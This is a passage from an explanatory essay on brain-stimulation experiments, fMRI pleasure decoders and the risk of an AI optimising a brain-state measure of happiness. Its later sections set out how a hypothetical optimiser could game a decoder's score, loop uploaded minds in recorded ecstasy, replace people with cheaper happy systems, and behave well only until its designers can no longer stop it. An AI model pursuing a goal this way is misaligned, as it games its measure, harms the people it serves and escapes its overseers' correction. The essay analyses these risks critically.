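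In other experiments, rats crossed an electrified floor to reach the lever that stimulated their brains. They tolerated far more pain for this than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal. When rats had only 45 minutes a day to eat or stimulate their brains, they nearly stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenters had not stepped in.

The rats sought the current very strongly, but none of these tests shows that they enjoyed it, because running, pressing and enduring pain all measure wanting.

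Some of the rats' behaviour is hard to reconcile with bliss. Milner reports that when rats could control how long the current lasted, they turned it off after a few seconds, and they soon learned to turn it off when an experimenter had turned it on. Yet they seemed compelled to restart it as soon as it stopped. According to Olds's 1970 article, a rat stimulated at some sites would press very rapidly for the current but escape from the box if it found a way out. Milner suggests that the current quickly becomes unpleasant, and may be unpleasant from the start. Olds proposed that the electrode simultaneously excited neighbouring reward and punishment cells, which would never normally be active together. If so, the rats may have felt some pleasure along with the discomfort.

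Lever pressing is an unreliable measure of wanting. Rats press more slowly once the current passes a certain strength, but they still pick the stronger of two currents when given a choice. Most rats also ignored the lever when they came back to the Skinner box the next day, until an experimenter gave them a free burst of current. This seems to conflict with the maze results, where rats ran without a free burst. Perhaps the results depended on which part of the brain was stimulated, since at some sites a rat needed hours of stimulation before it would press on its own.

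The current's effect on eating is a better clue to what it did. Olds found that stimulation towards the sides of the posterior hypothalamus made rats eat more, and that rats with electrodes there usually pressed at extremely high rates. Closer to the midline, where stimulation sometimes made them eat less, they usually pressed much more slowly. This puzzled him, because psychologists then thought that rewards worked by reducing drives such as hunger. The results are less puzzling if the current made the rats want both food and more current, rather than satisfying them as a good meal might.

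In *What psychological process mediates feeding evoked by electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus?* (1991), Elliot Valenstein and Kent Berridge tested whether the current makes rats eat by making food more delicious. They chose rats that ate when their lateral hypothalamus was stimulated, and gave them the taste reactivity test with the current on and off. With the current on, the rats showed no more liking for sugar and, if anything, more disgust, so the current was making them eat food that they liked no better than before.

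Their experiment measured the pleasure of tastes, so it can't rule out that the current itself caused some other good feeling. But unlike drugs in a hotspot, the current didn't increase liking for sugar, so it probably didn't activate the brain system that makes food pleasant. Berridge and Kringelbach go further and list the classic pleasure electrodes among the textbook candidates that may not generate pleasure after all.

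Dopamine is probably part of the explanation. In 1958 Olds gave rats chlorpromazine, a tranquilliser that pharmacologists later found to block dopamine receptors, among others. In one rat with an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus, the drug stopped the pressing at each of the six strengths of current. In another, with an electrode further forward, it reduced pressing by about a quarter at two strengths and had no effect at the rest, so the drug hadn't just made the animals too drowsy to press. According to Milner, the nerve fibres that an electrode excites directly are probably not dopamine fibres, because they have an insulating sheath and run down towards the midbrain, while dopamine fibres lack the sheath and run the other way.

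### Heath's patients

Unlike rats, people can say why they press a lever. Robert Heath, who founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, most of them came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, and Heath left the electrodes in place for days at first and later for years. He was especially interested in the septal area, near where Olds's first electrode had landed.

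The physiologist José Delgado summarised human results of this kind in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). In 23 patients with schizophrenia, septal stimulation increased alertness, sometimes with euphoria, pleasure or more talking.

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (Heath, 1963) described two patients who could stimulate their own brains. According to the abstract, patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". One of the two had narcolepsy, which made him fall asleep without warning. He carried a stimulator that counted his presses over 17 weeks, and he most often used the button that stimulated the septal region. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also helped keep him awake, so he had a reason to press it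 whether or not he enjoyed it.

The other patient, who had epilepsy, pressed the button connected to the middle of his thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, most often. He told Heath that it almost brought back a memory, and that he kept pressing to try to recall it. A researcher who saw only the number of presses might have concluded that this site gave him the most pleasure.

Heath's best-known patient is the man he called B-19, who was 24 and had epilepsy, depression and a history of drug use. Heath's 1972 paper, as quoted in Scientific American, reports that B-19 pressed the septal button 1,200 times on one occasion, 1,500 on another and 900 on a third. Later accounts usually repeat only the 1,500 figure. The 1,200 presses took three hours, or about one every nine seconds. That rate is modest compared with those of Olds's rats, though similar to what Olds found at some forebrain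 sites.

B-19 reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)" as well as sexual arousal, and he protested each time Heath took the device away. The abstract of *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also lists euphoria, relaxation and confidence. The protests and the arousal could both reflect wanting rather than pleasure. The reports of pleasure and warmth are harder to explain that way and are the strongest evidence from Heath's work that septal stimulation felt good.

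As the title of that second paper indicates, Heath was trying to make a gay man heterosexual. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, and he had repeatedly been hospitalised with suicidal depression, so he was hardly free to refuse. Heath showed him a pornographic film of a man and a woman, then paid a 21-year-old sex worker to have intercourse with him in a curtained room. During the intercourse, Heath stimulated B-19's septal area and recorded his brain waves from the next room. Heath declared the treatment a success and said that B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman. Scientific American notes that a more recent review of Heath's work casts doubt on this.

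Heath committed other abuses too. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* reports that he tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades, and that his department tested psychoactive drugs on prisoners under an army contract.

The abuses also make Heath's findings less reliable. B-19 depended on Heath for his treatment, perhaps for his release, and for access to the button, so he had a strong motive to tell Heath what Heath wanted to hear. Heath needed septal stimulation to feel good for the conversion to work, and he decided what to record. Valenstein criticised Heath in *Brain Control* in 1973, and later accused him of lacking controls and of reading what he wanted into the data. In his 1970 article, Olds wrote that human patients' reports had "often been confused" but repeatedly positive. The confusion deserves at least as much weight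 as the positive reports, since the patients who explained themselves most fully described frustration along with pleasure.

### The woman with the thalamic electrode

A case from 1986 is more trustworthy because the doctors who reported it were not trying to demonstrate a pleasure centre. In *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic back pain and controlled it herself at home. Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current also caused erotic sensations, which were strongest when she kept it on at a high level and added short bursts at the maximum. Like Heath's patient with narcolepsy, she never reached orgasm this way.

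At the worst stage she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current out of it. At times she begged her family to keep it away from her, then soon demanded it back. In later years she had attacks of anxiety and long periods in which she did almost nothing.

She found the sensations pleasurable, at least early on, so wanting alone doesn't explain her behaviour. But the pleasure doesn't seem large enough to explain what she did for it. She asked other people to stop her, which few people do when something simply makes them happy. She also kept wanting the stimulation as her life became more anxious and empty, so anyone who judged her happiness by the dial would have concluded that she was happier than ever while her life was getting worse.

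### Smiles, laughter and a request for more

Deep brain stimulation, in which a surgeon implants electrodes and connects them to a battery in the chest, lets doctors collect such reports more carefully. They can change the voltage while the patient is awake and ask at each step how it feels.

Some patients show obvious signs of pleasure during stimulation. *What's in a "smile"?* (Okun et al., 2004) reports that stimulation near the nucleus accumbens made a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel euphoric and smile on the side of the face opposite the stimulation. *Mirthful laughter induced by subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (Krack et al., 2001) describes two people with Parkinson's disease who laughed and felt amused when the current was high. Their reports of amusement matter because a current can also move facial muscles without causing any feeling.

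*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, whose electrodes reached the nucleus accumbens. As his doctors raised the voltage, he reported more happiness and less anxiety, until the happiness became almost overwhelming. They settled on a moderate setting. He later asked for a slightly higher one so that he could feel a little happier over the next few weeks, but his doctor refused.

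His request resembles B-19's protests, but it is better evidence of pleasure because he rated his happiness separately from his wish for more current, and the ratings rose with the voltage. He also found the highest setting too much, whereas someone driven only by wanting might have asked for the maximum. However, he was only one patient, and he knew that the doctors were changing the voltage. He also had severe anxiety, so some of what he called happiness may have been relief.

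Stimulation of the same region can produce something that looks more like motivation. In *Deep brain stimulation to reward circuitry alleviates anhedonia in refractory major depression* (2008), Schlaepfer and colleagues treated three people with severe depression. Soon after the current came on, one patient, who was in Cologne, said he had never visited the city's cathedral and would like to. He went the next day. Another wanted to take up bowling again. This was valuable for people who had lost interest in almost everything, but the first thing to return was a wish to do enjoyable things.

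An electrode in the nucleus accumbens could plausibly affect both wanting and liking, since the small hotspot there lies among sites that produce only wanting. Olds estimated that even his thin electrodes activated cells half a millimetre or more from the tip. Surgeons use much larger electrodes in people, so they cannot stimulate a hotspot alone.

### From the lever to the feeling

Many people who think about AI met this evidence through *Are wireheads happy?* (2010), an essay that Scott Alexander posted on the forum LessWrong. He uses the difference between wanting and liking to question the usual inference that wireheads must be having fun because they get upset when someone takes the current away and will do anything to get it back. Someone who paid a black-market surgeon for an electrode might end up "not even being happy", and merely want very much to keep the current running.

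The essay is right that pressing for stimulation doesn't establish pleasure. Heath's patient with epilepsy is a plainer example than any Alexander gives, because the patient pressed most for a current that only made him feel close to recovering a lost memory. The essay relies on rat experiments and doesn't discuss any patients. Its warning that a wirehead would end up unhappy is too strong as a general claim, since several people with electrodes said the current felt good. Whether a wirehead enjoys the current probably depends on its strength and where the electrode is. Alexander partly allows for this when he writes that a pursuit of liking alone would differ from wireheading only in where the probe sits.

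Alexander also concluded that if "utility" means whatever a person chooses, a machine that maximises utility is maximising wanting and might produce no happiness at all. A commenter objected that he had mixed up two meanings of the word, and Alexander agreed. In decision theory, a utility function only describes a consistent set of preferences, while utilitarian philosophers often use "utility" for pleasure or for what is good. A programmer can avoid part of the problem by telling the machine to maximise pleasure rather than choices, but if the machine learns what pleasure is by watching which buttons people press, it will learn about wanting.

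### Has any electrode produced lasting happiness?

The evidence for pleasure is weakest in the lateral and posterior hypothalamus, although animals press fastest for stimulation at some of these sites. Stimulation there made rats hungry without making food taste better, and rats that pressed for it never seemed to have had enough. Stimulating the septal area, or the part of the thalamus involved in Portenoy's case, produced some pleasure, often sexual, together with a craving that the pleasure didn't satisfy. The best evidence of euphoria comes from stimulation around the nucleus accumbens, in patients whose doctors were recording their feelings for medical reasons.

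The closest thing to a trial of whether stimulation makes people lastingly happier, rather than euphoric while the settings are being tested, comes from research on depression. In the largest randomised trial, *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2017), Holtzheimer and colleagues implanted electrodes in 90 patients, in an area beneath the front of the brain that seems overactive in depression. For six months, 60 patients received the current and 30 did not, without being told which group they were in. Twenty percent of the first group improved substantially, against 17 percent of the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

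All the patients then received stimulation, and after two years about half had improved substantially. That is encouraging for people whom other treatments had failed, but by then there was no untreated group to compare them with, and some might have recovered anyway. The trial also measured only relief from depression, and a person can stop being depressed without being especially happy.

No electrode has yet been shown to make anyone lastingly happy. Doctors have had little reason to try, because they see sustained euphoria as a side effect and lower the voltage when it appears. So nobody knows whether, at a higher setting, the feeling that the man with obsessive-compulsive disorder asked for would have lasted for months or faded and left him asking for more.

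## Can pleasure be read from recordings of the brain?

The doctors who adjusted the electrodes of the man with obsessive-compulsive disorder had to ask him how happy each voltage made him. A decoder, a statistical model that estimates a mental state from recorded brain activity, might one day make the question unnecessary. It could also serve as the measure h in a brain-state objective. Existing decoders can often distinguish a pleasant experience from a neutral one in people whose data were not used to train them. They are much worse at tracking how pleasant an experience is from moment to moment, and a high score is not yet good evidence that the brain activity it is based on causes pleasure.

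### How researchers train and test a decoder

Most decoders of emotion use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue a few millimetres across, and repeatedly records a signal from each. Researchers scan people while they taste, watch or listen to something, and label each scan with what the person was doing or how they said they felt. An algorithm then chooses a weight for each voxel so that the weighted sum

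score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

comes out high for pleasant scans and low for the rest. Here x₁ is the signal in the first voxel and w₁ is its weight. A positive weight means that activity in the voxel counts towards pleasure, and a negative weight means that it counts against.

With tens of thousands of voxels and a few hundred people, an algorithm can usually find weights that fit its training scans even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the decoder on scans left out of training. If they have 58 participants, they can train it on 57, predict the ratings of the remaining one, and repeat until everyone has been left out once.

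Testing a decoder on new people isn't enough if they watched the same thing as the people it was trained on. Ke, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching*, trained decoders on 16 people who had watched an episode of *Sherlock* and 35 who had watched one of *Friday Night Lights*. Other volunteers rated how positive or how intense their feelings were during each episode. For viewers left out of the *Sherlock* training, the decoder's predictions of positive feeling had an average correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, but about a fifth of the decoders trained on scrambled ratings did at least as well. A decoder can learn to recognise the scenes of a particular film, or the presence of Sherlock Holmes, which is enough to predict almost any rating that rises and falls with the plot.

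When Ke and colleagues tested each decoder on the other programme, the correlations for positive feeling fell to roughly zero. The correlations for intensity stayed above chance, at 0.27 and 0.20.

### The Kragel signature

*A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain* (Kragel, Treadway and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder that is the closest thing anyone has to a brain-state definition of human pleasure. They pooled scans of 494 people from 28 studies. Ten of the studies, with 224 people, involved something pleasant: music, pictures of food, erotic images, the prospect of money, or social scenes such as mothers watching videos of their babies. The other 18 involved pain, negative emotion or demanding mental tasks. Many brain areas respond to anything important, good or bad, so these other studies were needed as a comparison to find activity specific to pleasure.

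Kragel and colleagues limited the decoder to 35,291 voxels. These covered the areas where rodent experiments had found hotspots (the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum, the insula and the underside of the frontal lobes) and connected areas, including the amygdala, the hypothalamus, the midbrain and more of the middle of the frontal lobes. Most areas had both positive and negative weights. When the researchers replaced the weights within each area by their average, the decoder no longer responded more strongly to pleasure than to money. A definition that only named areas, such as "activity in the accumbens", would therefore have missed the differences within areas that the decoder relied on.

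The algorithm's training data did not include participants' ratings of their own pleasure. Each scan was labelled with the type of study it came from, so the algorithm learned to distinguish pleasant experiences from other kinds, not to measure how much pleasure each one gave.

To test the signature, Kragel and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pleasant scan scores higher than a randomly chosen scan from the comparison condition. Suppose two pleasant scans score 3 and 5, and two neutral ones score 1 and 4. There are four ways to pair a pleasant scan with a neutral one, and the pleasant scan wins in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect decoder gives 1. Kragel and colleagues ran four tests on people who had not contributed to the training:

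| Comparison | People | AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most pleasant drink against a neutral drink | 13 | 0.80 | 0.058 |
| Choosing funny captions for cartoons against choosing plain descriptions | 24 | 0.82 | 0.004 |
| Prospect of $5 against prospect of $1 | 26 | 0.68 | 0.083 |
| Winning money against losing it | 26 | 0.68 | 0.075 |

The humour result is the most impressive, because nothing in the training resembled it. The drinks result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with 13 people the true AUROC could plausibly be from 0.62 to 0.97. In a combined analysis of all four tests, the signature responded more strongly to the pleasant experiences than to money (p = 0.02).

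Kragel and colleagues interpret the weak response to money as a success because, they argue, money in these tasks is valuable but gives little pleasure. If people enjoyed winning more than this assumes, the signature failed to detect some real pleasure. Two of the ten "pleasant" training studies also used money, which is slightly at odds with this interpretation. But a second decoder, trained on monetary wins and losses, separated wins from losses with an AUROC of 0.85 and failed to pick out the pleasant experiences. The two decoders evidently respond to different things, which fits the separation of liking from wanting in rats.

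Another test used data from an earlier experiment in which about 20 people received the opioid blocker naloxone in one session and salt water in another, and looked at erotic images or worked for money. Naloxone reduced the pleasure they reported from the images and the signature's response to them by similar amounts. It had no significant effect on either measure for money. This is the best evidence that the signature tracks something close to felt pleasure, although both effects on the images were only just significant (p = 0.03 and 0.04).

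The signature's weights also tended to be higher where the gene for the mu-opioid receptor is more active, but the correlation was only 0.07. The correlation with the gene for one dopamine receptor was not clearly weaker, so the weights don't by themselves separate an opioid system for pleasure from a dopamine system for wanting.

### Following pleasure over time

A brain-state objective adds up pleasure over time, so it needs a measure that tracks how pleasure rises and falls. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied these changes in 58 people. Each lay in a scanner while a mouthpiece delivered liquid chocolate in one run and capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, in another. Throughout each 14.5-minute run, they rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt.

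Lee and colleagues trained one decoder to predict the rating itself and another to predict only its strength, so that intense pain and intense pleasure had the same label. In people left out of the training, the average correlation with the ratings was 0.11 for pleasantness and 0.25 for strength. Both decoders also beat chance in 62 new people. But the predictions accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in pleasantness and 6 percent of the variation in strength, the squares of those correlations. Activity in seven of the 48 brain areas they examined could predict both pleasure and pain, and neither the accumbens nor the ventral pallidum was among the seven.

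Scanning each person for much longer has helped only a little. Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026), in *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, analysed 18 hours of scans from each of three people, who smelled 160 odours. The best area for ranking the pleasant odours was the orbitofrontal cortex, with a correlation of 0.19. Decoders trained on either the pleasant or the unpleasant odours could not rank the other group. In the orbitofrontal cortex they did slightly worse than chance, which may mean that activity there partly reflects how strongly an odour affects a person, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly. This complicates the description of part of that area as a pleasure barometer.

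The March 2026 preprint *Decoding of arousal and valence from fMRI data obtained during emotion inductions* is more encouraging. It used 150 film clips and 150 written scenarios with 132 people, and decoded both pleasantness and intensity for each kind of material, though less well for the scenarios. Ke and colleagues may have failed to decode pleasantness because they used only a few films, or because they looked at how activity in different brain areas rose and fell together rather than at the activity itself.

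The emotion decoders that the University of Hong Kong announced in May 2026 don't measure pleasure. According to HKU Bulletin's *Mind over Matter* (2026), they measure fear and emotional intensity, and were trained on what people reported feeling in situations that resemble everyday life. HKU (2025) says the intensity decoder works for experiences as different as seeing a loved one and watching a horror film. An optimiser that used it to measure happiness would therefore have no reason to prefer seeing a loved one to watching a horror film.

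Benjamin Becker, the psychologist who led the Hong Kong work, also told the Bulletin that every earlier fear decoder had failed in more lifelike situations. Kragel and colleagues trained their signature mostly on people looking at pictures, so it may fail in them too.

### Electrodes inside the brain

Implanted electrodes record the brain's electrical activity directly and can record from one person for days. The volunteers are usually people with epilepsy whose doctors implanted the electrodes to find where their seizures begin.

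USC Viterbi's *Researchers Decode Mood from Human Brain Signals* (2018) describes a study of seven such patients, who occasionally answered 24 questions about how they felt. For each question, they tapped one of seven buttons between a negative word and a positive one, such as "depressed" and "happy". The researchers built a decoder for each patient that predicted changes in these answers over several days. In *An Amygdala-Hippocampus Subnetwork that Encodes Variation in Human Mood*, Kirkby, Luongo and colleagues found that patients' reports of their mood also varied with activity in a network linking the amygdala and the hippocampus, two structures deep in the temporal lobe.

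The USC engineers hoped to use their decoder to control brain stimulation, using the estimated mood to decide whether and how to apply the current. Such a device would be a very weak optimiser with a brain-state objective. They planned to treat unhealthy extremes of emotion, not to maximise the mood score, and a doctor could still ask the patient whether the treatment was working.

Hibbard's early proposal depended on reading happiness from faces, but newer recordings suggest that expressions and mood are quite separate in the brain. In *Distinct neural temporal architectures encode rapid social expressions and sustained internal mood*, Kakusa, Gopal and colleagues (2025) filmed epilepsy patients for several days while recording their brain activity. They collected 1,396 spontaneous smiles, 3,746 neutral expressions and 336 reports of mood. Activity in the side of the temporal lobe distinguished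 smiles from neutral faces with 79.5 percent accuracy, and the pattern was similar across patients. Activity in emotional areas reflected mood in only 5 of the 12 patients with enough data. The features that best decoded expressions failed to predict mood, and vice versa.

The seven failures might reflect a lack of data, since each patient gave only about 28 mood reports on average. Mood also changes more slowly than pleasure, so a smile could still be a fair sign of a pleasant moment. But if an engineer trained a decoder on smiling faces to detect happiness, it would probably detect smiles instead.

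### Does the activity cause the pleasure?

A decoder can detect pleasure by using brain activity that accompanies pleasure without causing it. Someone enjoying chocolate is also tasting sweetness, paying attention, swallowing, perhaps smiling, and deciding what rating to give, and any of these could help a decoder guess that the person is enjoying something. Producing the same activity in someone wouldn't necessarily give them pleasure.

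Some brain signals about happiness can occur when the person isn't happy. Discover Magazine's *The Brain May Use a Common Neural Code to Read Emotion* describes an experiment in which 24 people watched and listened to actors, and an algorithm used their brain activity to distinguish the characters' happiness, sadness, disgust and fear. Emory University's *How the Brain Charts Emotion in a Map-like Way* (2026), on later work from Kragel's laboratory, reports that the hippocampus represents concepts of emotions, arranged partly by how pleasant they are. A poorly designed decoder might therefore give a high score to someone who is only thinking about joy or recognising it in another person.

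Kragel and colleagues illustrated the problem when they removed the hotspot areas from the signature and repeated the tests. The signature did not become significantly worse at detecting pleasant drinks, and it became slightly better at detecting humour. When they kept only the hotspot areas, it could still detect the drinks, but its AUROC for humour fell by 0.33, to about the level of guessing. This shows that information about pleasure is available in places that may have no part in producing it. It doesn't show that the hotspots are unnecessary for pleasure, because removing an area from a decoder is very different from removing it from a brain.

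To find out what causes pleasure, researchers have to change brain activity and see whether the pleasure changes. Naloxone is a crude tool for this because it blocks opioid receptors throughout the brain, so it cannot show which part of the signature matters. Ultrasound is more precise. *Oxford scientists uncover how the brain resolves emotional ambiguity* (University of Oxford, 2026) describes using it to alter activity in the amygdalas of healthy volunteers without surgery. The volunteers became more likely to approach neutral faces and slower to respond to neutral and happy ones, but their ability to learn from feedback didn't change. Stimulating a different area had different effects.

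In *Intracranial stimulation and EEG feature analysis reveal affective salience network specialization* (2023), patients rated faces as happier while an electrode stimulated their dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the middle of the frontal lobes. Both experiments show that a brain area affects how people judge faces, but not that it makes them feel good. The euphoria that patients reported during stimulation near the accumbens is more direct evidence, but that stimulation was a crude current at one site, not a pattern of activity spread over 35,291 voxels.

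### What fMRI adds to the problem

An fMRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of neurons. When neurons become more active, nearby blood vessels usually deliver more oxygen-rich blood over the next few seconds. A decoder trained on fMRI therefore estimates pleasure from the blood's response to brain activity, and some of that activity merely accompanies the pleasure.

Researchers dispute how well the blood signal reflects brain activity. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025), by Samira Epp and colleagues, reported that in many voxels the fMRI signal moved in the opposite direction to the tissue's oxygen use. Some tissue seems to meet higher demand by extracting more oxygen from the same blood. A reanalysis of their data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, found that the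 estimates of oxygen use were too noisy to classify 77 percent of voxels either way. The reanalysis makes the original result look much less alarming, and the success of so many decoders suggests that the blood signal is a reasonable guide to activity under ordinary conditions.

An optimiser need not keep conditions ordinary. If its objective refers to the fMRI signal, it could improve the reading without changing the neurons, either by using drugs to alter the blood supply or by replacing the blood with another substance.

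### Using a decoder as a target

A decoder that measures pleasure well can fail as a goal for an optimiser. Suppose a decoder uses two voxels, with weights of 2 and −1, and researchers have tested it on people whose signals mostly lie between −1 and 1. In an ordinary pleasant state, the signals are 0.5 and 0.2, so their weighted sum, or dot product, is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

Some decoders use cosine similarity instead, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two lists of numbers:

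cosine similarity = (w · x) / (|w| |x|)

The length of the weights is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, and the length of the pleasant state is √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54. The similarity is therefore 0.8 / (2.24 × 0.54), or about 0.66, and the highest possible value is 1. It depends only on the proportions of the pattern, not its strength, which is useful when one scanner gives stronger signals than another.

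| State | Signals | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pleasure | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Forced activity | (5, 0) | 10 | 0.89 |
| Faint pattern | (0.02, −0.01) | 0.05 | 1 |

An optimiser that maximised the dot product would produce the forced state rather than ordinary pleasure, because the forced state scores more than twelve times as much. Doubling the signals doubles the score, so the optimiser would build brains with the first voxel driven as hard as possible and the second suppressed, limited only by the tissue and its budget. Nobody has tested the decoder on anything like these brains. The score would be the same whether the person felt ecstasy, had a seizure or felt nothing.

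Under cosine similarity, the optimiser would build the faint pattern. Its signals are exactly proportional to the weights, so it gets the maximum score although the brain is hardly doing anything. Making the pattern stronger would use more energy without raising the score. An optimiser with limited energy would therefore make very many systems, each with the weakest activity that still counted.

The Kragel signature uses cosine similarity, and real people scored far below the maximum of 1. The most pleasant drink scored 0.03 on average and the funny captions scored 0.14. A score of 1 would require a pattern across all 35,291 voxels that no participant came close to. The scores also can't be compared between studies. Choosing plain descriptions for cartoons, the dull control task, scored 0.12, well above the pleasant drink, and even losing money scored about as high as the drink. Researchers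 can ignore this because they compare conditions within one study, but an optimiser that used the raw score as its measure h would rank captioning cartoons above enjoying a drink.

An optimiser might not need to scan anyone to find high-scoring experiences. *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, an article in The Decoder, describes TRIBE v2, a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people to predict the brain's response to any video, sound or text. Someone could connect such a model to a pleasure decoder and search millions of videos for the highest predicted score. The top-scoring video might be delightful, or it might score highly only because of an error in either model.

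Designers could cap the score, or restrict the optimiser to states similar to those in the decoder's tests. Either limit would rule out the forced state, but also any pleasure greater than people have felt in a scanner. Neither would help if the decoder relied on activity that merely accompanies pleasure, because the optimiser could reproduce that activity at ordinary levels without the pleasure.

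All these failures arise because an objective that counts a decoder's output is a marker objective. An optimiser with an experience objective would have reason to trust that output less as a brain became less like those in the tests. But it would need another way to tell what an unfamiliar brain feels, and the decoders described here ultimately depend on people's reports or on researchers' assumptions about what people enjoy.

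## Why might an optimiser keep less than a whole person?

A brain-state objective, whether it measures opioid activity in hotspots or the output of a decoder, scores something that happens in a small part of the body. A person's legs, liver and childhood memories add to the score only if they help keep that part supplied and active. They use energy either way, and an optimiser with limited energy could use it instead to produce more of what the objective scores.

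### From electrodes to a loop of bliss

Bostrom uses "perverse instantiation" to mean satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that the people who set it did not intend. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, traces the idea to genies and King Midas, and to *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story in which robots built to guard people from harm end up operating on the brains of those who are unhappy.

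In one of Bostrom's examples, which the think tank IEET describes in its summary of the book, programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Bostrom thinks programmers overlook such methods because people dismiss them without noticing, whereas an AI might treat them like any other option.

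Bostrom first imagines an AI pursuing the goal "make us happy" by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of living people. Patients with such electrodes have often reported as much craving as pleasure, but he assumes the AI can place them correctly. He then points out that electrodes are an inefficient way to maximise pleasure. The AI could do better by uploading people, or copying each brain into a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce its functions (a whole-brain emulation). It could then give the emulation the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of the resulting ecstasy, and repeat that minute forever on fast computers.

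A person with an electrode still has a body and could in principle get up and go to work. An emulation has no body, but it can think, remember and change its mind until the loop begins, after which it only repeats the recorded minute.

The formula for total happiness gives an optimiser no reason to avoid this repetition, since the last of the 525,600 minutes in a year counts as much as the first. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would get through more than 500 million such minutes a year. A living person would get bored, but the recording contains no boredom. In a passage that IEET quotes, Yudkowsky imagines aliens with almost human values but much less capacity for boredom, who might devote most of their computing power to replaying a single perfect experience.

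Muehlhauser and Helm describe a possibility between the electrodes and the uploads. A machine could restructure people's brains so that one experience it could easily provide, such as lying still on the ground, became as pleasant as possible. If liking works in people as it seems to in rats, the machine would need to provide only that one experience, and could put the rest of its effort into amplifying people's reaction to it.

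Bostrom adds that the AI would prefer the loop to the electrodes only if the resulting digital minds still counted as "us". If "us" means living human bodies, uploads don't count, and the AI has reason to stop at something like the electrodes. If it means whatever continues a present person's mind, the emulation may qualify when it first wakes up, but it is much more doubtful that a minute of it on repeat would.

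An AI whose goal is simply "maximise pleasure" doesn't have to please existing people, so it need not start with a person. The goal also sets no limit on how many minds it can make. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings that are much better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing, and notes that software can be copied quickly and exactly once there is hardware to run it. An optimiser therefore has a reason to prefer software, provided the software feels pleasure or the objective doesn't require it to.

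### Why people are rarely the cheapest method

Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in 2008, while criticising Hibbard's proposal. He supposed that the machine pursued happiness itself instead of smiles, and asked what it would take happiness to be. A tiny "Super Happy Agent", consisting mostly of a reward centre that represented a large number, might meet the machine's definition. Even if the designers somehow gave it the ordinary human concept of happiness, it might kill everyone and create some other kind of sentient life that didn't mind being happy all the time in a little jar. Under such a goal, death is bad only because it removes happiness, and a replacement that produces more happiness from the same resources more than makes up for the loss.

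He also explained why tests might not reveal the problem. A weak machine can make people happy only in familiar ways, such as helping or entertaining them, so its goal would seem to work well. It would build substitutes for people only once it was strong enough to do so, and by then its designers might be unable to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an essay on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue against the hope that an AI will look after people because people supply something it values. Their example is an AI that values symmetry. People are symmetrical, and they make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if its idea of symmetry happened to favour human bodies, it would do better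 to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones using few resources than to let the present population move around freely.

Their example of chickens is closer to the case of happiness. Farmers have no cheaper source of eggs than hens, so they keep many hens, often in very unpleasant conditions. Breeders have also made some modern chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows. A farmer who values an animal only for its product has a reason to keep it productive only until a cheaper source of that product exists.

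A miserable person isn't a source of happiness, although a miserable hen can still lay eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that an AI would be different if it wanted people to be happy because it cared about their welfare. An experience objective therefore protects people from neglect better than a love of symmetry would. It doesn't protect the parts of a person's life that add nothing to her pleasure, or prevent her from being replaced by something that is happier or needs fewer resources. A marker objective is much closer to the egg case, since an optimiser can produce activity in a hotspot whatever the rest of the person is going through.

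### What one megawatt would buy

A resting human body uses roughly 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. If every part of the brain used power at the same rate, 1 percent of it would need 0.2 watts. Suppose an optimiser has one megawatt (a million watts) to power whole people, brains without bodies, or pieces of hedonic tissue, which is the brain tissue that produces or amplifies pleasure. Suppose also that each piece is the size of 1 percent of a brain.

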